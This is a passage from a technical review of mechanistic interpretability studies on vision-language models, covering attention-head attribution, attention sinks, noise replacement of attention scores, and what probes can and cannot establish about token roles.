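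Kim and colleagues therefore removed many heads together. For each photograph they ran the model 10,000 times, each time cutting a random 75% of the heads off from the image, and recorded the score of the correct word. They rescaled this score so that 1 meant every head was intact and 0 meant none was, then fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here *x* is 1 if head *n* kept access to the photograph and 0 if it lost access, and θ is the head's estimated contribution. The researchers call the method head attribution.

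In the dog example, each head keeps its access in a quarter of the runs. The score is always 1 when the first head is intact. When it is not, the score averages 0.25, because the second head is intact in a quarter of those runs. The first head's fitted contribution is the difference, 0.75, and the second head's is the same. If the researchers removed only 12.5% of the heads each time, each contribution would be 0.125, and both heads would look minor. This fits their finding that removing more than half of the heads gave better rankings. But the two contributions of 0.75 add up to more than the whole effect, so they describe a head's importance when most of the others are missing, not its importance in the intact model.

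The method used to cut a head off from the image also matters. The blocking experiments used zero ablation, which removes the image's contribution altogether and so measures what having an image adds. Kim and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the image's keys and values in a head with their averages over 100 photographs. The head still receives something that resembles an image, so this method measures what a specific photograph adds to a typical one. Mean ablation should also make a model less likely to respond that there is no image, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B often did under total blocking.

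The linear model explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in the score on held-out combinations of heads across the ten multimodal models tested, which came from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. The researchers then ranked the heads and restored them one by one, starting with none. Ranking by head attribution reached 80% of the full score with fewer heads than ranking by image attention or by the effect of removing single heads.

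Bringing the score below 20% required removing many more heads than were needed to reach 80%, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models evidently have more heads that can replace one another. Similarly, the gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were enough to retrieve a letter from a panel but were rarely necessary for it.

### Why contribution did not follow attention

A head's contribution did not correlate clearly with its attention to the image in any of the ten models. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended heavily to the image but contributed little. Kim and colleagues conclude that image attention does not reliably indicate a head's importance.

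They averaged each head's attention to the image over all the text positions, about 20 in this prompt, so their result is less damaging to the role studies than it appears. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, three tokens in the marker that opens the model's turn were enough to preserve 97.7% of the score that the important heads produced. Suppose one head gives the image 0.6 of its attention at those three positions and 0.1 at the other 17, while a second head gives it 0.3 everywhere. The first head averages 0.175 and the second 0.3, although the first attends twice as much to the image at the three positions that matter most. Gupta and colleagues measured attention at each step of the answer, so their attention shares do not have this problem.

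But the averaging probably does not fully explain the mismatch, since Wahba and colleagues found a similar one between heads' attention to a named object and their effect on its name.

Attention was more informative about which parts of the image mattered. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with image tokens in place of heads, removing 75% of the tokens at a time. They compared each token's contribution with the attention it received, giving more weight to attention from influential heads and text positions. The correlation in LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.70, so attention accounted for about half of the variance in contribution. Most of the important tokens were on the main object, but many of the object's tokens contributed nothing, and a few background tokens did contribute. An attention map is therefore a rough guide to where the information came from, if one already knows which heads to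 look at.

The same study found that almost no image information reached the answer through the question's words. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that these words were an important route for image information in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The type of ablation may explain the difference, since their zero ablation in the lowest layers left the question's words with no image information. The tasks also differ, because asking whether a door is wood or metal specifies more about the relevant image information than asking for the name of the main object. Kim and colleagues also traced the flow only through the most important heads, which are mainly in the middle and later layers.

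The important heads were similar for similar objects and changed little when the researchers reworded the question. But every answer in the study was the name of an object, so it is unknown whether the model uses different heads for a connective. Finding out would take a lot of compute. Analysing one word took about 0.81 GPU-hours per image, so analysing all 15 words of the strawberry answer would take about 12 GPU-hours.

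### Sinks inside the image

The start marker is easy to exclude when comparing attention to different parts of the input. Attention sinks inside the image are harder to exclude, because the image's share of attention ordinarily includes them.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, measured attention to image patches, averaged over all heads in the last four layers, while Qwen3-VL models transcribed blurred text in 160 video frames. Two or three patches without relevant content, out of a median of 944 image tokens, received 41% of the image attention in the 4B model and 32% in the 8B model. In the median frame, one of these patches received the most attention for 98% to 100% of the tokens. A map that marked only the most-attended patch would therefore mark the same spot for nearly every word, whatever the word's role.

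Once the researchers excluded these patches, the peak became informative. In a separate set of photographs taken with smart glasses, when the models wrote a word that text-recognition software had also located, the peak fell on that word in the image 41% of the time for the 4B model and 34% for the 8B model, compared with about 2% by chance. An early version of the researchers' own model had also seemed to spread its attention more widely than the model it came from, but the difference disappeared when they excluded the sinks.

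Attention sinks don't invalidate every claim about the attended region. In the middle layers of the model that Kaduri and colleagues studied, attention usually peaked on or next to the named object, so a fixed patch can't always have drawn the most attention. How much sinks matter evidently depends on the model and the layers.

They also affect what a rise in the image's share means. In this invented example, the share rises from 0.10 in the lead-in to 0.17 at the fruit's name in both cases.

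| | Lead-in | Fruit's name |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: sinks | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Case A: rest of the image | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Case B: sinks | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Case B: rest of the image | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In case A, attention to the useful part of the image more than doubles, so the total share understates the effect of role. In case B, attention to the useful part stays the same. Gupta and colleagues subtracted the image's average share, which removes a constant sink but can't distinguish the two cases. Dividing the image share into sink and non-sink patches at each role would distinguish them without a new experiment on the model.

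Tang and Shin treated a patch as a sink if its mean attention was more than 50 times that of the median patch. This rule could also exclude a small object that the model describes throughout its answer.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, identified sinks from the patches' internal vectors instead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same irrelevant patches drew attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Their vectors had extremely large values at positions 1415 and 2533, as did the vector of the start marker. The researchers therefore compared the values at these positions with the typical size of the vector's entries:

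$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

*D* is the number of entries in the vector. A patch counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. This rule does not depend on how much attention a patch receives, so it would not exclude an object merely because the model kept attending to it. However, the positions depend on the underlying language model, so researchers have to find them for each one.

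When Kang and colleagues removed the sink patches, the quality of the model's answers did not change significantly. This is the best evidence that these patches contribute little. But some highly attended background patches do contribute. Kim and colleagues found a few that helped the model name the object, possibly because vision encoders sometimes store information about the whole image in such patches.

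### Replacing attention scores with noise

In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the attention scores with random numbers. They chose a range of layers in each model, ranked the heads in each layer by how much they attended to anything other than the image, and replaced scores for heads in a band of that ranking. The table gives each model's benchmark scores before and after the replacement.

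| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers changed | 1–27 | 1–27 | 18–23 | 21–27 |
| POPE | 86.1 → 87.4 | 86.5 → 87.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 86.2 → 87.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 59.4 → 60.5 | 65.8 → 66.5 | 47.7 → 47.6 | 56.7 → 59.1 |
| 3DSRBench | 53.5 → 53.9 | 55.6 → 56.6 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 55.5 → 56.7 |
| MMMU | 47.8 → 48.3 | 51.8 → 51.8 | 34.1 → 35.2 | 41.5 → 41.0 |
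| VMCBench | 72.3 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 74.8 | 48.7 → 50.7 | 66.8 → 67.8 |
| HallusionBench | 67.0 → 69.1 | 69.2 → 70.4 | 41.6 → 42.7 | 46.9 → 47.0 |
| MathVista | 61.5 → 61.6 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 21.9 → 22.9 | 63.7 → 64.3 |

Twenty-four of the 28 scores rose, and the largest drop was about half a point. Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the computation behind visual attention is redundant.

The small gains may partly reflect how the researchers chose the settings. They compared several ranges of layers and bands of heads on VMCBench, then reported results on VMCBench and on three benchmarks it draws from: MMMU, RealWorldQA and MathVista. The evidence that the modification does no harm is stronger. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, modifying the other ranges in the later layers also produced scores slightly above those of the unmodified model.

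The replacement also affected only 30% of the heads in a quarter of the layers in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, or about 7.5% of all heads. Wider replacements sometimes greatly reduced performance. Replacing the attention scores in every head of the same layers lowered this model's VMCBench score from 67.8 to 30.1. Replacing them in layers 2 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, instead of 18 to 23, lowered its score from 50.7 to 30.5.

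These results are compatible with the blocking experiments if the researchers replaced only the scores between image patches, because the model could still attend to the relevant patches as it generated the answer. The decoder may have little need to combine information across patches, since the vision encoder has already done so. If the researchers replaced the scores from text to image, the results would be harder to reconcile with the loss of accuracy that Gupta and colleagues found when they blocked attention to the image at the fruit's name.

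The paper's appendix describes the noise only as having the same shape as the "target attention scores". Other details suggest that the noise replaced attention between image patches. As an alternative to noise, the researchers inserted attention maps from the vision encoder, which contain only scores between patches. Their argument that models misdirect their visual attention also rests on links between patches. When they replaced the scores with noise in every head of layers 1 to 27 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model still answered 69.3% of questions about scanned documents correctly. This would be surprising if attention from the text to the page had been random in all those layers.

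Xi and colleagues attribute the damage from replacing scores in text-focused heads to disrupted representations of the text, which noise between patches could not cause directly. This counts against reading their description as referring to attention between patches, although that reading is still more likely.

Even if the noise replaced text-to-image scores, the main results would not contradict the blocking results outright. Gupta and colleagues blocked the image in every head, while most heads here kept their learned scores. A head with noise scores also still attends to the image, though without regard to its content, so some visual information gets through.

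The benchmarks limit what the results imply about token roles, because most of their questions call for yes or no, a letter or a few words, and so hardly involve connective tokens or a handoff between tasks. Models that write out their reasoning first did much worse when their attention scores were replaced. With the replacement in every head of layers 1 to 27, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 79.1% on VMCBench, but MM-Eureka-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with the same architecture, scored 16.1%. Two smaller reasoning models scored below 9%. Results this low on multiple-choice questions suggest that many answers were unusable, rather than that the models misread the images. Xi and colleagues do not report the reasoning models' unmodified results, and the models differ in training as well as answer length. Still, an attention pattern that seems redundant when a model only has to choose a letter may be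 necessary when it has to write several hundred tokens first.

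## What probes can and cannot establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from values recorded inside a model. Unlike blocking, boosting or replacing attention, probing does not change what the model computes. If attention follows a token's role, a probe should be able to predict the role from the attention.

### Training and testing a probe

Researchers run the model on many examples, record a vector *h* for each one, and label each example with the property they want to study. The simplest probe is linear. It gives each label *k* the probability

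$$p(k \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_k$$

Training adjusts *W* and *b* while the model stays fixed. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples they left out of training.

Suppose a probe has to tell a fruit's name from a number using only the shares of attention on the image and on the puzzle. Training might produce the score 40 × (image share − puzzle share). An image share of 0.17 and a puzzle share of 0.10 give a score of 2.8, or a 94% probability that the token is a fruit's name. Shares of 0.06 and 0.20 give −5.6, or less than 1%.

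A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early text model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

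| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network did not do meaningfully better than the linear probe on the real tags, and it could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a model's internal vectors may make even the control's random labels easier to learn, so accuracy on those labels does not measure the probe alone.

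Control labels don't catch every shortcut. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows and trained probes on the vectors of single image patches. Some probes for the colour of shape A were almost perfect because they reported whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not it belonged to A. The researchers removed this shortcut by adding diagrams without a shape A, which the probe had to label as such, and testing the probe on layouts that were not in the training data.

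### Information that the model does not use

Even a sound probe shows only that a model's vectors contain the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information that probes can find in it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final vectors, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

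| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. It did need information about parts of speech. The last column matters for the 45 tags, because removing the same number of directions at random was enough to ruin a large share of the predictions.

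Whether a model uses the information can also depend on the layer. Yoshida and colleagues took all the patches from which a probe could recover a property, replaced their vectors with an average vector, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing random patches. For questions about a shape's form, the drop was 52.0 points larger than with random patches when the vectors were replaced at the start of the language model. It was 10.4 points larger at layer 18 and no larger at layer 35, although the probes did about equally well throughout. Presumably, the text positions had already received the relevant information from the image by layer 35.

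A model can also depend on a position where a probe does poorly, so a weak probe is poor evidence that the position doesn't matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision model trained to count objects. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the total poorly from the vector of an object's patch, yet copying that vector from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the vector had no effect.

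### Heads for perception, recall and inference

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for heads that specialise in one cognitive function. They had GPT-4.1 split questions about images into short subquestions, which human annotators then checked. This left 5,744 subquestions, each labelled with one of eight functions. Three concern vision: perceiving simple features such as colour, perceiving objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five are extracting information from text, recalling facts, mathematics, inference and decision-making.

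The model answered each subquestion, and another language model picked out the most important tokens of the answer. In an answer about the glaze on a chicken, these were "glaze", "light", "brown", "glossy" and "texture". For each head, Jiang and colleagues averaged the output over the chosen tokens and attached the average output of all heads in the same layer. A separate linear probe for each head and function then had to tell correct answers involving that function from correct answers involving the others:

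$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\theta \cdot [\,\bar{x}_{\text{head}}\,;\,\bar{x}_{\text{layer}}\,]\big)$$

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads reached 90% accuracy on held-out questions, counting all eight functions together. The best heads for the perceptual functions attended mostly to the image, while those for recalling facts attended mostly to text.

To test whether the model's performance depends on these heads, the researchers masked the top 10% for each function by shrinking their output to a thousandth of its original size. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on the mathematical subquestions fell to 0%, compared with 65.9% when they masked the same number of random heads. On the inference subquestions, accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 85.3% for random heads. The effect was much less consistent on other benchmarks. The table shows accuracy before and after masking on 200 questions each from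 OK-VQA, which requires general knowledge about a photograph, and Clevr-Math, which asks arithmetic questions about simple objects.

| Model | OK-VQA, object and scene heads masked | Clevr-Math, mathematics heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 → 7 | 94 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 → 55 | 70 → 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 → 44 | 20 → 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 → 53 | 93 → 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21 → 18 | 14 → 14 |
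| Gemma 3n E4B | 20 → 21 | 14 → 13 |

Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop in all models, but only three of the twelve scores fell steeply. The Gemma models' scores were already too low to fall much further.

The layer average raises a further doubt. All heads in a layer share it, so a head with no useful information of its own can score well if the rest of its layer is informative. The top heads may then cluster in a few layers, and a tenth of all heads is enough to fill several layers. Random heads are spread over the whole model, so masking them would do less damage for that reason alone. One of the paper's comparisons supports this doubt. Without the layer average, masking the top mathematics heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B left accuracy at 85.4%, against 92.7% for random heads. With it, the figures were 2.4% and 87.8%. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control. Some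 of the damage was also general, since in one case the masked model wrote only the placeholder "Your answer here".

The main limitation for studying token roles is that each label applies to a whole subquestion. "Brown" and "texture" get the same label, connective tokens mostly drop out, and averaging removes any change from one token to the next. The probes also use the attention heads' outputs rather than where the heads attend. Subquestions about mathematics and colour differ in topic, so a probe could succeed by detecting topic rather than function. Jiang and colleagues checked that wording and length overlapped across the functions but report no test with control labels.

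### Predicting correct answers from attention

Other probes use attention itself, but to predict whether the answer is right. The main results come from *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, May 2026). *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) has the same first author, code, set of 3,090 questions and headline figures. The two papers report one study and count as one piece of evidence, though they differ in places. For example, a probe on PaliGemma's internal vectors has an AUROC of 0.834 on one benchmark in the May paper and 0.738 in the June paper.

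The researchers tested the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when the model's attention is concentrated on one part of the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, they measured how widely attention was spread over the image and how many separate clusters it formed. Neither measure correlated with correctness (−0.012 and 0.001). A classifier trained on 11 such features was right 52% to 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

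A larger probe, trained on the attention to each of 576 image patches in each of LLaVA's 32 layers (18,432 numbers), did better, with an AUROC of 0.725. This doesn't contradict the result for the 11 features, because the larger probe had far more detail and was trained for a single model. It may also have had access to the image's total share of attention, because its formula uses the attention maps before they are rescaled to sum to one. The spread and cluster measures came from the rescaled maps, which lack that information. A probe on LLaVA's internal vectors did much better than either, with an AUROC of 0.956.

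Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Because masking removes the patches themselves, this shows that accuracy depends on the information in them, but not how that information travels through the model.

A model can attend to the right place and still get the answer wrong, so a wrong answer does not by itself count against the claim that attention follows a token's role. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. In one case the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. PaliGemma attended closely to a dog in a red collar but answered that the dog was not wearing one. Attention was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the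 day was rainy.

Attention and correctness were also separate on Fruit-Math, where LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended to the puzzle while writing numbers that were nearly always wrong. If the shares of attention were identical in right and wrong answers, they could reveal every token's role but not whether the answer was correct. Mann and colleagues also averaged attention over all the tokens of an answer, so their measurements could not have detected a change in attention with token role.

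### A probe for token role

Answering the question calls for a probe that predicts each token's role from its attention shares. No published study appears to have trained one. The closest work is by Jiang and colleagues, but it differs in the ways described above.

The inputs for a role probe are easy to obtain. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) already computes the shares of attention that each generated token gives to the image, the prompt and the earlier output, averaged over heads and layers. A role probe should keep the heads separate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, that would give three shares for each of 1,152 heads, or 3,456 numbers per token. Internal vectors would be a poor input because a vector that determines the next word nearly determines its role as well, so the probe would be almost guaranteed to succeed. The labels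 would have to come from the text alone, as they did in Fruit-Math.

The probe then needs a rival that sees everything except attention. Let *a* be the attention shares at step *t*, and let *z* hold the token's position, the newest input word, and the entropy of the next-token prediction without the image. If *r* is the true role, the gain from attention over *N* held-out tokens is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p(r_t \mid a_t, z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

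If the baseline probe typically gives the true role a probability of 0.6 and the full probe gives it 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41. If the baseline already gives it 0.9 and adding attention doesn't raise that, the gain is zero.

Fruit-Math as it stands would be a bad test, because position, word and predictability almost fix the role between them. The materials have to pull these apart:

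- **Position.** The answers should come in both task orders, because a probe could otherwise use the growing share of the earlier words as a clock.
- **Word identity.** The same word should appear in different roles. "Orange" can name a fruit in the photograph or a colour in the puzzle, and "12" can be a value on a chart or the result of a sum. Some fruits should appear only in the test.
- **Predictability.** Some prompts should mention the fruit in advance.

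Control labels can show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used them on text-only models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Their probes predicted whether the hidden state at each step of a written solution would produce the right answer when copied into a prompt that asked only for the answer. Early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by recognising an early step. To test this, they shuffled the labels among steps at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between the labels and the questions. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 with real labels and 0.55 with shuffled ones, so position explained little of the probes' accuracy.

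They also held out whole questions, because neighbouring steps of one solution resemble each other. Tests of a role probe should likewise hold out whole answers, and should also include unseen templates and free captions. Performance could drop considerably in these further tests. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested their LLaMA probes on other tasks, the average AUROC fell to 0.66.

### From the probe to an intervention

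A successful role probe would show that attention differs by role beyond what position, wording and predictability explain, but not that the model depends on the difference. Testing that requires changing the attention of the heads that vary with role, and the probe's weights are an unreliable way to find those heads. Suppose head A's attention share equals a role signal plus some noise, and head B's share is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts B from A, so B gets a large weight even though its share does not vary with role. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that their probes' weights pointed in a different direction from the actual difference between the two groups (a median cosine of 0.30 for LLaMA, where 1 would mean the same direction). Picking the heads whose average shares differ most between roles would be safer.

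When the model writes the fruit's name, researchers could then set those heads' attention shares to their usual values for writing the number. Unlike a 50-fold boost, this keeps the shares within their natural range. As controls, researchers would make an equally large change in other heads of the same layers, and make the original change at a connective token.

Gandikota and colleagues show how specific such a test can be. When they stopped the comma in a list from attending to the letter just written, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. When they stopped the comma from attending to a colon instead, 99.8% of answers stayed the same. In the fruit test, if the model wrote a noun or number from the puzzle instead of "strawberry", that would mean it depends on the role pattern in those heads. If "strawberry" stayed just as probable, either the pattern has no effect on the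 word or other heads can make up for its loss. Changing larger groups of heads together would help distinguish these two explanations.
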